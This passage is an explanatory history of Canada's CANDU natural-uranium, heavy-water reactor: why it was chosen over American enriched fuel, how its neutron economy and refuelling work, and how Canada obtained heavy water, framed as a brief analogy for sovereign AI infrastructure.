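# CANDU: Canada's Natural-Uranium Reactor as a Route Around American Enrichment, and What It Suggests for Sovereign AI

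## Enriched uranium, American supply and why Canada chose another route

CANDU (Canada Deuterium Uranium) is a Canadian nuclear power reactor design that runs on natural uranium, as it comes out of the mine. It can do so because it uses heavy water, a rare form of water that contains the heavier hydrogen isotope deuterium and absorbs very few neutrons. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water and so need enriched uranium, which takes a large and costly plant to make. In the 1950s and 1960s, a Western country that wanted enriched uranium in quantity could, in practice, get it only from the United States government. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which the federal government created in 1952, developed CANDU with the provincial utility Ontario Hydro and private manufacturers. The first station, a small one, fed power into Ontario's grid in June 1962.

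### Fission, enrichment and the light-water reactor

Natural uranium contains two main isotopes, forms of the element that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight. About 0.7% of the atoms are uranium-235, and almost all the rest are uranium-238. When a slow neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits. This process, called fission, releases heat and two or three neutrons that can split other nuclei.

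Keys (1955), scientific adviser to AECL's president, explained what happens to a reactor's neutrons in *The Peacetime Applications of Atomic Energy*, a talk to Toronto's Empire Club. Ten fissions release about 25 neutrons, and ten of these must each cause another fission to keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 captures many of the others and turns into plutonium, which can be used in both reactor fuel and bombs. The reactor's structure absorbs some of the rest, and some escape.

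Neutrons released by fission move too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them down. Ordinary water slows neutrons very well, but it also absorbs many of them, and natural uranium contains too little uranium-235 to sustain a chain reaction despite that loss. One solution is to use a moderator that absorbs fewer neutrons, such as heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. According to La Radioactivité's *Canadian reactors using natural uranium and heavy water*, a French educational page, a deuterium nucleus captures neutrons 600 times less often than an ordinary hydrogen nucleus, and the only other suitable moderator is very pure graphite. The other solution is to keep the ordinary water and enrich the fuel, which means raising its share of uranium-235, usually to between 3 and 5%.

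Enrichment is hard because no chemical reaction will usefully separate two isotopes of an element this heavy. The early American plants turned uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pumped it through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 pass through slightly more readily because they are lighter, at 349 atomic mass units against 352 for those containing uranium-238. Each barrier raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most the square root of 352/349, or about 0.4%, so a plant making reactor fuel needs more than a thousand stages in series.

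If *f*, *p* and *t* are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the discarded "tails", then by mass balance each kilogram of product needs (*p* − *t*)/(*f* − *t*) kilograms of feed. With natural uranium at 0.711% as feed and tails at 0.25%, a kilogram of 4% fuel needs about 8.1 kilograms of natural uranium. The industry measures the effort of separation in separative work units (SWU), and producing that kilogram of fuel takes about 5.8 SWU.

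The light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as both moderator and coolant, grew out of the US Navy's demand for nuclear submarines. J.A.L. Robertson, a former director of fuel and materials research at AECL, explains the connection in *Chapter 4* of his book on nuclear energy. A submarine needs a small reactor core, which enriched fuel in a steel pressure vessel makes possible. The United States already had enrichment technology from the war and an industry able to make the vessels. Westinghouse, which had built the navy's reactor, then offered the same type to utilities.

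### How Washington came to control the fuel

The United States built its first enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for the wartime bomb. In the early 1950s it added very large ones at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio, also for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had given a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that made it. The Act also barred Americans from exchanging information on the industrial use of atomic energy with other nations until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. It made no exception for Britain and Canada, the wartime partners.

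President Eisenhower replaced the American policy of denying other countries nuclear material with one of supplying it under conditions. In his "Atoms for Peace" address to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, he proposed that governments contribute uranium and fissile material to an international pool for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which he had intended to run the pool, was founded in 1957, but the pool remained small. Countries instead obtained fuel through bilateral agreements.

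Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the United States to transfer nuclear material to another country once the two governments had signed an agreement for cooperation. The recipient had to promise to safeguard the material, to keep it out of weapons and any other military use, and not to pass it on except as the agreement allowed. Dozens of governments signed, including Canada in June 1955. Because a light-water reactor needs fresh fuel every year or so, a foreign utility that bought one needed American goodwill for the decades the station would operate.

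Until rival suppliers entered the market in the 1970s, a Western utility that wanted enriched uranium by the tonne effectively had to buy it from the United States. Atomic Insights' *Letter from the Editor*, an admiring editorial on CANDU, describes a worldwide American monopoly on civilian enriched uranium that lasted until the mid-1970s. This slightly overstates the monopoly, since Britain had its own enrichment plant at Capenhurst and the Soviet Union fuelled reactors within its bloc.

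### Why Canada chose natural uranium

Canada came to heavy water through what Johnston (2009), in *Creating a Canadian Profession*, calls "a wartime accident". French physicists had obtained nearly all the world's heavy water, about 185 kilograms, from a Norwegian company, and two of them took it to England in 1940 as France fell. From late 1942 the team worked in Montreal because American security rules had kept it out of the United States. The project's main product was NRX, a research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, which started up in July 1947 on natural uranium and heavy water.

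Robertson holds that this wartime assignment gave Canada a head start but did not determine the design of CANDU. AECL's technical history, *Canada Enters the Nuclear Age* (Hurst, Critoph and colleagues, 1997), gives this view some support. It recounts that a planning group at Chalk River began in 1944 by concentrating on fast-neutron and gas-cooled reactors and paid little attention to heavy water. No one suggested an improved heavy-water reactor as the successor to NRX until April 1948.

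From then on, though, the path to the power reactor was fairly direct. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Wilfrid Bennett Lewis*, Lewis, the British physicist who directed research at Chalk River, decided in 1949 on a large heavy-water research reactor, later called NRU. It would build on the wartime speciality, use Canadian uranium and make plutonium for sale. Foster and Brooks (2001), in *CANDU Origins and Evolution*, describe the first power-reactor concept, of 1954 and early 1955, as "a direct evolution of NRU". Foster had been on the design team and later became AECL's president, so this is a first-hand account, though written long afterwards.

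Canada's choice of heavy water as a moderator is hard to explain without its wartime experience with heavy-water reactors. A shortage of enriched fuel cannot explain the choice, because Britain and France also built early power reactors for natural uranium but used graphite. They had already built graphite reactors to make plutonium for bombs.

In 1951 Lewis sketched a heavy-water power reactor and estimated that the cost of its electricity would be within the commercial range. Hurst and colleagues list the facts he had to go on. Fuel in NRX had yielded 3,000 megawatt-days of heat per tonne and could still contribute usefully to a chain reaction. American experiments inside NRX were cooling fuel with water at power-station temperatures and pressures, with zirconium as a possible sheath. NRU's designers planned to change its fuel without shutting it down.

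From then on, Lewis insisted that neutrons were worth money and should not be wasted. The Americans and the British had less reason to care, because their first power reactors came out of military programmes. Canada had no such programme to cover the cost, and its one likely customer, Ontario Hydro, already sold cheap hydroelectricity.

Lewis gave the alternatives some attention. *Some Economic Aspects of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (Lewis, 1955), his paper for the United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, included sections on enriched uranium and on the comparative costs of light and heavy water. But the engineers who joined the study team in 1954 may not have been entirely free to recommend an alternative. *Development Of The CANDU Reactor*, a luncheon address to a conference on CANDU fuel, reports Foster's opinion that Lewis would have insisted on another team if the engineers had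 not recommended heavy water and natural uranium.

In speeches of the time, domestic uranium usually came up alongside worries about coal. Keys said in 1955 that Ontario had used practically all its available hydroelectric sites and would need other sources of power by 1962 or a few years later. He called Canada's uranium an additional incentive to go nuclear. Smith (1960), president of Canadian General Electric, the firm then building the first CANDU prototype, made the fuller argument in *Putting The Atom To Work*. He calculated that without competitive nuclear power, southern Ontario's power stations would be burning more than 30 million tons of imported coal a year by 1980. This would cost about $300 million a year, at least 85% of it paid in American dollars. Ontario had its own uranium, and Canada had pioneered the reactor that could use it without enrichment.

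So a wish to depend less on the United States is on record by 1960, but it concerned coal from Pennsylvania and Ohio, and Smith never mentioned enrichment. Canada's uranium mines also needed customers by then. Physics Today's *Canada's nuclear future brightens* (2021) recounts that the American commission began cutting its uranium orders in the late 1950s and the Ontario mining town of Elliot Lake went bust. The lost orders gave Canadians a good reason to like a natural-uranium reactor in 1960, but they cannot have led Canadians to choose one six years earlier.

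The cost of an enrichment plant is a plausible motive but is less well documented. Bratt (1998) gives it as one of two reasons for Canada's choice in *CANDU or CANDON'T*, a study of Canada's reactor exports, but cites no source. The closest official statement is in AECL's *A Canadian Approach to Nuclear Power*, a technical report from around 1960. AECL argued that a reactor could burn natural uranium so thoroughly that the used fuel could be treated as waste, which would avoid much capital spending and many unsolved problems of the enriched fuel cycle. AECL was probably thinking mainly of the cost of reprocessing, the chemical recovery of useful material from spent fuel. An enrichment plant would have been a further capital expense, and a very large one for a country with no weapons programme to share the cost.

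Colin Hunt of the Canadian Nuclear Society gave a different explanation, telling Physics Today that the CANDU design stemmed in large part from Canada's inability to make the large castings that a light-water reactor's pressure vessel requires. The dates cast doubt on this as an explanation for Canada's choice of natural uranium. The 1954 design had a steel pressure vessel. The designers did not begin to study a change to pressure tubes, hundreds of which hold the fuel in a modern CANDU, until March 1957, when a firm in Scotland was already building the vessel.

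The causation seems to run largely the other way, from the choice of fuel and moderator to the use of tubes. Heavy water needs more space between the fuel rods than ordinary water does, so a full-sized natural-uranium reactor would have required a vessel far bigger than a light-water reactor's. According to the luncheon address, manufacturers of the day could not make a vessel that large, and tubes avoided the need for one. A weaker version of Hunt's point still holds: Canadian industry could not have copied the American reactor unaided.

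The remaining motive, independence from American decisions, is the one that makes CANDU interesting as a precedent. Atomic Insights states it most boldly, saying that Canada consciously meant to make its nuclear industry "independent of American political decision making", but the editorial cites no supporting document. Bratt gives the same motive, also without a source. Both were writing decades later, when the value of not needing American fuel had become obvious.

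Canada was quite comfortable with American help in the 1950s. To pay for the NRU reactor, it arranged to sell the reactor's used fuel to the United States for the plutonium it contained. The deal also secured supplies of fuel and heavy water. In 1954, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the American commission, announced in Time's *Science* column that the commission would supply fuel elements for Canada's new heavy-water reactor. According to Foster and Brooks, W. B. Lewis switched the power reactor's fuel from uranium metal to uranium dioxide in October 1955 after tests in NRX for the United States Navy, and an American tubing supplier helped develop the fuel's thin zirconium sheath.

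None of this disproves the motive. A country can rely on an ally for research and still not want to depend on that ally for power-station fuel. Smith's silence is also weak evidence, because he headed a company with close corporate ties to the American General Electric and had little to gain from complaining about Washington over lunch.

Timing probably mattered more. Lewis made his proposal in 1951, and the study team began work early in 1954. On 30 August of that year, Eisenhower signed the Act that opened the way to exports of enriched fuel. So when the Canadians chose natural uranium, they had no dependable American offer of power-reactor fuel, and the practical alternative was to build their own enrichment plant. They chose the reactor they knew how to build and could fuel from their own mines. That choice also freed them from reliance on American enrichment, whether or not anyone in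 Ottawa or Chalk River had made that the priority.

A sovereign AI stack is the set of chips, data centres, energy, data, models and applications that a state can keep using without another state's permission. CANDU is a useful comparison because Canada, a middle power with real industry but on a far smaller scale than America's, avoided depending on American enriched uranium by building a reactor that ran on natural uranium.

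## How a reactor runs on natural uranium

A reactor's multiplication factor, *k*, is the rate at which it produces neutrons divided by the rate at which it loses them. When *k* = 1, each fission leads, on average, to one more, so the reactor is "critical" and its power stays constant. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Breaking *k* into its parts shows how far natural uranium falls short of 1 in ordinary water, and why it can reach 1 in heavy water.

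### Following the neutrons

In a reactor so large that hardly any neutrons escape, *k* is the product of four factors:

*k* = ε × *p* × *f* × η

*Reactor Physics* (2003), a training manual from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), follows 1,000 fast neutrons through a CANDU core. Some split uranium-238 nuclei before they slow down, which adds 26 neutrons, so the fast fission factor, ε, is 1.026. As the neutrons slow, they pass through energies, called resonances, at which uranium-238 absorbs them very strongly. This removes 96 neutrons and leaves 930, so the resonance escape probability, *p*, is 930/1,026, or 0.906.

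The surviving neutrons are now "thermal", meaning that collisions with the surrounding atoms have slowed them about as much as they can. The moderator, the metal tubes and other non-fuel materials absorb 72, and the fuel absorbs 858. The thermal utilisation, *f*, is the fraction absorbed by the fuel, 0.923. The reproduction factor, η, is the number of new neutrons released for each thermal neutron the fuel absorbs. It is only 1.166 here because many absorptions cause no fission. The 858 absorptions yield 1,000 new neutrons, and the cycle repeats. In a real core some neutrons also leak out, so η has to be slightly higher, near 1.2.

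Fresh natural uranium does better than this. According to the CNSC manual, a thermal neutron absorbed in it has a 55% chance of causing fission, and each fission of uranium-235 releases 2.43 neutrons on average. That makes η about 1.34. The other three factors must multiply to at least 0.75, so the reactor can lose about a quarter of the neutrons and still sustain a chain reaction.

The choice of moderator matters because the moderator affects both *p* and *f*. With more moderator between the fuel rods, more neutrons slow down away from the uranium-238, which raises *p*, but the moderator also absorbs more thermal neutrons, which lowers *f*.

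Physicists express a nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons as a target area, measured in barns. Hydrogen measures 0.333 barns, according to a data table from the European synchrotron laboratory ESRF, and the CNSC manual gives 7.58 barns for an average atom of natural uranium. About 23 hydrogen atoms therefore absorb as many thermal neutrons as one uranium atom. Deuterium absorbs over 600 times less than hydrogen, so matching one uranium atom takes roughly 14,000 deuterium atoms.

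The CANDU 6, a roughly 700-megawatt model that Canada sold abroad, has 265 tonnes of heavy water in its moderator system, according to the Canadian Nuclear FAQ's *CANDU Nuclear Power Technology*. Its core holds about 90 tonnes of uranium, so there are some 35 molecules of heavy water for each uranium atom. If ordinary water replaced the heavy water in the same proportion, its hydrogen would absorb three times as many neutrons as the uranium. *f* would drop to about 0.25, and *k* could not exceed about a third. This rough estimate assumes that neutrons spread evenly through the core. They are denser in the moderator, which would lower both figures further.

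Using much less water raises *k*, but not enough to sustain a chain reaction. With three molecules of ordinary water per uranium atom, *f* rises to about 0.79. Even with CANDU's values for ε and *p*, *k* would be only 0.99, and the real figure would be lower because uranium-238 captures more neutrons when the rods are close together. In experiments at Oak Ridge in 1944 and 1945, simple arrangements of natural-uranium metal rods in ordinary water fell just short of criticality. Uranium dioxide, the ceramic that CANDU uses, is even harder to make critical because it contains fewer uranium atoms in the same volume. The CNSC manual describes heavy water as the only possible moderator for natural uranium dioxide. The early British and French graphite reactors used uranium metal instead.

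*Introduction to Reactor Physics* (Rouben, 2002), a course by AECL's manager of reactor core physics, ranks moderators by how well they slow neutrons divided by how readily they absorb them. Ordinary water scores 62, graphite 165 and heavy water 5,000. Heavy water's high score is due entirely to its low absorption. It is about eight times worse than ordinary water at slowing neutrons, so the fuel channels must be 28.6 centimetres apart, centre to centre, which makes the core large.

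Heavy water must also be very pure, at least 99.75% by weight, because even a little ordinary water absorbs many neutrons. By Rouben's figures, lowering the moderator's purity by 0.1 percentage points would reduce the energy obtained from the fuel by about 5%.

Rouben also accounts for every 1,000 neutrons in a CANDU 6 in steady operation, when its core contains both fresh and nearly spent fuel:

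| What happens to the neutrons | Number per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Fuel absorbs them as thermal neutrons | 786.5 |
| Uranium-238 captures them as they slow down | 89.4 |
| Fuel absorbs them while they are still fast | 31.7 |
| They leak out of the core | 29.0 |
| Pressure tubes and calandria tubes absorb them | 27.5 |
| Control devices, fuel sheaths and other parts absorb them | 21.2 |
| Heavy water absorbs them | 14.7 |

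Heavy water takes up the most space in the core but absorbs fewer neutrons than the thin metal tubes. Engineers call this sparing use of neutrons "neutron economy". Some of the neutrons that uranium-238 captures are also useful, because they make plutonium that fissions in place and supplies about half the energy of a CANDU reactor.

Fresh fuel has a margin of about 8% over what a chain reaction needs, ignoring neutron leakage. The margin grows for the first 40 to 50 days as plutonium builds up. It then shrinks as the uranium-235 runs down and fragments of split atoms accumulate, some of which absorb neutrons strongly. By the time operators remove the fuel, it has typically yielded 7,500 megawatt-days of heat per tonne, a measure called burnup.

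### The calandria, the tubes and the fuel

Water hot enough to drive a turbine will boil unless it is under high pressure, about 100 atmospheres in a CANDU. A light-water reactor contains this pressure in one thick steel vessel around the whole core. A CANDU 6 contains it in 380 horizontal pressure tubes, each about 10 centimetres across and 6 metres long. The tubes pass through the calandria, a stainless-steel tank that holds the moderator at low pressure. Canadian firms could make the calandria, but not a giant pressure vessel.

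Several hundred metal tubes in a reactor core could easily absorb too many neutrons. Rouben points out in *Basic CANDU Design* that steel tubes would have stopped the chain reaction. The design works because it uses zirconium, which absorbs very few neutrons. Chalk River's research for the American programme had helped bring the metal into use.

Each pressure tube sits inside a wider calandria tube, with carbon dioxide gas insulating the gap between them. The moderator can therefore stay at about 70°C while much hotter coolant flows through the pressure tubes. Because the control rods move in this cool, low-pressure water, coolant pressure cannot blow a rod out of the core, an accident that designers of light-water reactors must guard against. The moderator can also carry heat away if the reactor loses its coolant and the emergency cooling fails, according to the *CANDU 6 Technical Summary*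 (AECL CANDU 6 Program Team, 2005). However, about 4% of the reactor's heat ends up in the moderator, where it is too cool to make steam for the turbine.

Because the coolant is separate from the moderator, it does not have to be heavy water. AECL cooled a prototype at Gentilly, Quebec, with boiling ordinary water, but the reactor had control problems. AECL also cooled a research reactor in Manitoba with an organic liquid, which raised worries about fire. All commercial CANDUs use heavy water as the coolant too, because it absorbs fewer neutrons.

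CANDU fuel is simple, with only seven kinds of component in a bundle. In a CANDU 6 bundle, 37 thin zirconium-alloy tubes hold pellets of uranium dioxide, and plates at each end hold the tubes together. The bundle is half a metre long and contains about 20 kilograms of uranium. *Some Reactors CANDU*, from Atomic Insights, notes that a typical light-water fuel assembly is four metres long, weighs 500 kilograms and needs far more expensive machinery to make and move. Workers often load CANDU pellets into their tubes by hand. Rouben argues that even a small country that buys a CANDU can readily learn to make the fuel. Making fuel locally is a separate gain from avoiding enrichment, because a country with uranium but no fuel factory would still depend on someone else.

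### Refuelling at full power

Operators shut down a light-water reactor every year or two, open the vessel and replace part of the fuel. Each new load must contain enough extra uranium-235 to last until the next shutdown, and neutron absorbers offset the excess at first. Natural uranium contains too little uranium-235 to provide that excess. According to *CANDU Development*, which Torgerson wrote when he was AECL's vice-president for research, a CANDU core has a third to a half of the fissile content of a reactor of similar size. CANDU operators therefore have to add fuel almost continuously, and the separate pressure tubes let them do so without stopping the reactor.

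Two remotely controlled machines refuel the reactor. They lock on to opposite ends of a fuel channel, match the coolant's pressure and remove the plugs that close the channel. One machine pushes in four or eight new bundles, and the other receives the used bundles pushed out. The machines then put the plugs back and detach. They load neighbouring channels from opposite ends, which keeps the power even along the core.

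Rouben says operators refuel about two channels a day at full power, putting eight new bundles in each. The CANDU 6 Program Team gives about ten channels a week. A simple calculation gives a rate between the two. A reactor producing about 2,060 megawatts of heat at a burnup of 7.5 gigawatt-days per tonne uses some 275 kilograms of uranium a day, or about 14 bundles.

This method removed the need for refuelling shutdowns and for most of the absorbers that restrain fresh fuel. It also lets operators take out a leaking bundle as soon as they find it. But it made the fuelling machines essential. If they stopped, operators could compensate for about a week by draining light water, which absorbs neutrons, from control compartments in the core. They could then withdraw absorbing rods and continue for several weeks, but only at falling power. Refuelling during operation also lets operators remove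 fuel early, when its plutonium is better suited to weapons, so inspectors have to watch the machines closely.

The effect of refuelling without shutdowns on output is harder to judge. The CANDU Owners Group's *CANDU Reactors* reports that one unit at Pickering, near Toronto, ran continuously for 894 days in the 1990s, then a world record. But according to the Canadian Nuclear FAQ, by September 2004 the average CANDU had produced 71% of its rated output over its lifetime, against 74% for pressurised light-water reactors, the most common type. The CANDU 6 units averaged 85%, but they were younger. Refuelling this way clearly helps, but long repairs at older stations had cancelled out the benefit across the fleet.

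### Uranium, enrichment and spent fuel compared

Suppose a light-water reactor uses fuel enriched to 4.5%, and the enrichment plant leaves 0.25% uranium-235 in its tails. By the mass balance, each kilogram of fuel requires

(4.5 − 0.25)/(0.711 − 0.25) = 9.2 kilograms of natural uranium.

The other 8.2 kilograms become tails. To find the work of separation, engineers assign a value to uranium at each level of enrichment:

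*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]

Here *x* is the share of uranium-235, written as a fraction. The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium approaches either pure isotope. The separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

SWU = *V*(product) + 8.2 × *V*(tails) − 9.2 × *V*(feed)

The three values are 2.78 for the fuel, 5.96 for the tails and 4.87 for natural uranium. With unrounded masses, the formula gives 6.9 SWU for one kilogram of fuel.

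A burnup of 45 gigawatt-days per tonne is typical for light-water fuel of this kind, though many utilities now exceed it. If both reactors turn 33% of their heat into electricity, one gigawatt-year, the output of a large station running all year without a break, requires the following:

| Per gigawatt-year of electricity | CANDU | Light-water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Burnup, gigawatt-days per tonne | 7.5 | 45 |
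| Natural uranium, tonnes | 147 | 227 |
| Enrichment, SWU | 0 | 169,000 |
| Depleted uranium in tails, tonnes | 0 | 202 |
| Spent fuel, tonnes | 147 | 25 |

On these assumptions, CANDU uses 35% less natural uranium than a light-water reactor and produces six times as much spent fuel by weight. A utility with a large light-water station would have had to buy the 169,000 SWU of enrichment from the United States every year.

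Published estimates of the uranium saving vary widely. The CANDU Owners Group claims about 15%, while other accounts give 30 to 40%. Much of the difference can come from assumptions about the light-water reactor. If the enrichment plant leaves 0.20% uranium-235 in the tails, each kilogram of fuel takes 8.4 kilograms of natural uranium instead of 9.2, but 7.7 SWU instead of 6.9. Plants tend to do this when enrichment is cheap compared with uranium. That change cuts CANDU's saving to 29%. If the light-water fuel also reaches 50 gigawatt-days per tonne, and CANDU converts 31.5% of its heat to electricity instead of 33%, the saving falls to 17%. Recycling plutonium from light-water fuel would reduce it further.

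The Owners Group does not list its assumptions, but a uranium saving of 15% is believable compared with a favourable light-water case, and 35% compared with an ordinary one. Either saving is useful but modest. For a country worried about its suppliers, doing without enrichment mattered more.

### Drawbacks and engineering responses

The extra spent fuel is less alarming than its weight suggests. The quantity of fission fragments, which produce most of the early heat and radiation, depends mainly on how much energy the fuel has yielded, so six tonnes of spent CANDU fuel contain roughly as many fragments as one tonne of spent light-water fuel. According to the CANDU 6 Program Team, the fuel, new or used, also cannot go critical in air or ordinary water in any arrangement, which simplifies storage. A station keeps used bundles under water for several years and can then move them to dry containers,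 but the containers, transport and eventual burial still have to accommodate the larger volume. Slightly enriched fuel, at about 0.9 to 1.2% uranium-235, would last longer and reduce that volume. AECL adopted the idea in later designs, though it would bring back some dependence on enrichment.

Heavy water also produces tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen with a half-life of 12.3 years, when its deuterium captures neutrons. *CANDU reactors*, an introduction by the American nuclear engineer Touran, describes tritium as a low-level hazard that is difficult to contain and readily enters living things. CANDU stations make more of it than light-water stations. Their operators dry the air inside the buildings to recover heavy water that has leaked as vapour, and they monitor tritium releases, which in Canada are typically below 1% of the regulatory limit. Ontario Hydro also built a plant at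 Darlington, east of Toronto, that has extracted tritium from the province's heavy water since 1988.

The most serious safety problem is the positive void coefficient, which means that losing coolant makes the chain reaction slightly stronger. In a light-water reactor, the coolant is also the moderator, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. A CANDU's moderator is in a separate tank and stays there when the coolant is lost. Rouben explains that, without coolant around the fuel rods, fewer neutrons slow down inside the bundle. More of them stay fast enough to split uranium-238, and fewer slow down near the fuel to the energies at which uranium-238 readily absorbs them. Plutonium in older fuel offsets part of the increase.

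Engineers measure such changes in milli-k, each a change of one part in a thousand in the balance between neutrons produced and lost. Emptying the whole core of coolant would add 10 to 15 milli-k or more. A break in a large pipe could add 4 or 5 milli-k in the first second, which is more than the normal control system can handle. About 0.5% of the neutrons in a CANDU appear only after a delay, as fission fragments decay, and these delayed neutrons make the reactor controllable. Adding about 5 milli-k would let the reaction grow without waiting for them. The CNSC manual warns that power would then rise uncontrollably fast, as it did at Chernobyl.

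CANDU's designers responded with two independent shutdown systems. One drops 28 cadmium rods into the core, and the other injects a solution of gadolinium, a strong neutron absorber, into the moderator. Either can remove more than 50 milli-k of reactivity in about a second. Heavy water also slows any surge, because a neutron in a CANDU takes about 30 times longer to cause the next fission than one in a light-water reactor. These are strong protections, but the shutdown systems have to act within about a second in an accident that would by itself tend to shut down a light-water reactor's chain reaction.

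Pressure tubes also wear out. Years of heat, pressure and neutron bombardment make them lengthen, widen and sag, and corrosion slowly adds deuterium to the metal, which can make it brittle. Designers now use a zirconium alloy with 2.5% niobium, and spacers keep each tube from touching the cooler tube around it. Operators inspect the tubes and eventually replace them. The first replacement at Pickering began in 1983, only twelve years after the station opened. The second reactor at Rajasthan, in India, was out of service for four years while workers fitted new tubes. The Canadian Nuclear FAQ describes an updated CANDU 6 with a planned life of 50 years and one replacement of its fuel channels midway. The steel vessel of a light-water reactor usually lasts longer than a set of pressure tubes, but a utility cannot practically replace it.

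## Heavy water, the input that replaced enriched fuel

A CANDU needs no enriched fuel, but it cannot start without heavy water. Miller (2001) notes in *Heavy Water* that a reactor running on enriched fuel needs more of it for as long as it operates, while a CANDU loses only about 0.5% of its heavy water a year. Miller, an AECL chemist who had helped get Canada's heavy-water plants working, knew how hard the first several hundred tonnes were to obtain. Canada got them from the United States for its early reactors.

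### From ordinary water to reactor grade

In ordinary water, about 145 of every million hydrogen atoms are deuterium. A deuterium atom weighs twice as much as an ordinary hydrogen atom, and this large difference makes the two behave differently enough for a chemical process to separate them. Most Canadian heavy water came from the Girdler sulphide process, in which deuterium moves between water and hydrogen sulphide gas:

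H₂O + HDS ⇌ HDO + H₂S

Deuterium (D) tends to collect in the water, and does so more strongly at low temperatures. When the two substances reach equilibrium, the water holds about 2.3 times as much deuterium as the gas in a cold tower, but only 1.8 times as much in a hot one. The process uses that difference in four steps:

1. Natural water flows down a cold tower, at about 30°C, while hydrogen sulphide bubbles up through it. Deuterium passes from the gas into the water.
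2. The enriched water flows down a hot tower, at about 130°C, against the same gas. Some deuterium now passes back into the gas, and the water leaves with less deuterium than it had at the start.
3. The gas carries this deuterium up into the cold tower, where the incoming water takes it up. Because the gas circulates in a closed loop, deuterium accumulates between the two towers.
4. Operators draw off part of the enriched flow at that point and send it to a smaller pair of towers, which repeats the cycle.

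According to *An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham, 1998), the plant at the Bruce nuclear site, on Lake Huron, used three such stages to reach 25% deuterium. It then distilled the product to 99.85%, which is reactor grade. Distillation works because heavy water boils at a slightly higher temperature than ordinary water. It is practical only at the end, when little water is left to boil. Miller calculates that a plant using distillation from the start would have to boil about 100,000 times as much water as it produced.

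Even the sulphide process leaves most of the deuterium behind. A pair of towers can extract at most 1 − 1.8/2.3, or about 22%, of it, so a plant needs roughly 30 tonnes of water for each kilogram of heavy water. It also needs more than 10 tonnes of steam per kilogram. At that rate, the steam needed to make one CANDU 6's heavy water carries about as much heat as the reactor produces in seven weeks at full power.

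Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic and corrodes steel. *Heavy water* (Twigg and Chang, 1983), an article by two AECL engineers, describes corrosion as an everyday problem that had forced the plants to develop a careful programme for choosing and testing materials. The water also foamed in the towers until engineers found additives that stopped it. Miller calls the process "a triumph of engineering stubbornness". Its one real attraction was that the exchange is fast and needs no catalyst.

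### The first fill and its cost

A CANDU 6 holds about 450 tonnes of heavy water, with 265 tonnes in its moderator system and a little under 200 in its cooling circuits. At the 2001 price Miller gives, around $300 per kilogram, the first fill would cost about $135 million, or $190 per kilowatt of capacity. If the whole station cost between $2,000 and $3,000 per kilowatt, a plausible range for the time, heavy water made up roughly 6 to 10% of the capital cost. The share would have been higher when the heavy-water plants were new and working badly.

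Replacing lost heavy water is cheap compared with the original fill. At a loss rate of 0.5% a year, the reactor needs a little over two tonnes annually, worth about $700,000. Over 40 years, the losses add up to a fifth of the original fill.

A light-water reactor of the same size, running at full power on 4.5% enriched fuel, needs about 118,000 SWU of enrichment a year. At $150 per SWU, roughly the price in Canadian dollars around 2001, this costs nearly $18 million a year. Interest at 8% on $135 million of heavy water comes to about $11 million a year. Interest is a fair measure of the cost because the heavy water keeps most of its value and can go into another reactor later. On these figures heavy water is somewhat cheaper than enrichment, but the two would cost the same at an interest rate of about 13%.

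The gain in security was much larger. A CANDU with a few tonnes of heavy water in reserve could run for years after a foreign supplier refused to sell more. If a light-water reactor's fuel supplier did the same, the reactor would need new fuel at its next shutdown unless its owner had stockpiled some. But a heavy-water supplier could still prevent a new CANDU from starting, so a country that wanted to keep building reactors needed its own heavy-water plant or a seller it could trust.

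### American supply, from Trail to the first power reactors

Canada had a heavy-water plant during the Second World War, but the United States controlled its output. The mining company Cominco made hydrogen by electrolysis at Trail, British Columbia, and American scientists saw that the plant could also produce heavy water. According to Waltham, the United States government agreed in 1942 to pay for the equipment. The heavy-water plant eventually cost $2.8 million to build and about $700,000 a year to run. It made about six tons a year from 1944 to 1956, all for the American nuclear programme.

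The Society for the Preservation of Canada's Nuclear Heritage describes the contract as secret and says that Canadian authorities discovered it when they needed heavy water themselves. Waltham, however, writes that C. D. Howe, the Canadian minister of munitions and supply, had acquiesced in the arrangement, although the government did not officially learn of it until August 1942.

In either version, Canada had no claim on heavy water made in its own territory. In November 1942 the National Research Council asked for the first year's production to go to the Montreal laboratory. Relations between the Montreal and Chicago groups then broke down, and the Americans used the water in the world's first reactor to run on natural uranium and heavy water, which started up near Chicago in May 1944. Montreal got its share only after the two sides repaired relations in April 1944.

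Trail closed because large American plants using the sulphide process had made it uneconomic. This left Canada with no heavy water production as it was designing its first power reactors. Brown (2024), in *Heavy Water and the Cape Breton Connection*, a newspaper article for the nuclear heritage society, recounts that the American Atomic Energy Commission supplied heavy water from its stockpile to the early reactors in Ontario and Quebec and to those Canada sold to India, Pakistan and Taiwan. So the first CANDUs avoided American enriched fuel but could not have started without American heavy water.

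### Glace Bay

AECL asked for bids to build a Canadian heavy water plant in the early 1960s. Brown writes that it preferred western Canada for its cheap fuel and refinery experience. Allan MacEachen, an influential federal minister from Nova Scotia, persuaded cabinet to favour his province. The contract went to Deuterium of Canada, a new company in Cape Breton, where jobs were scarce. Its president, Jerome Spevack, had helped invent the sulphide process at Columbia University during the war.

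Historic Nova Scotia's *The Glace Bay Heavy Water Plant* gives the company's 1963 offer as 200 tons a year at $20.50 per ton. The price must have been per pound, since at $20.50 per ton a year's output would have sold for $4,100. Industrial Estates Limited, a development company owned by the province, took a controlling interest. Construction began in September 1964 with a budget of $28.5 million, of which Nova Scotia committed $12 million.

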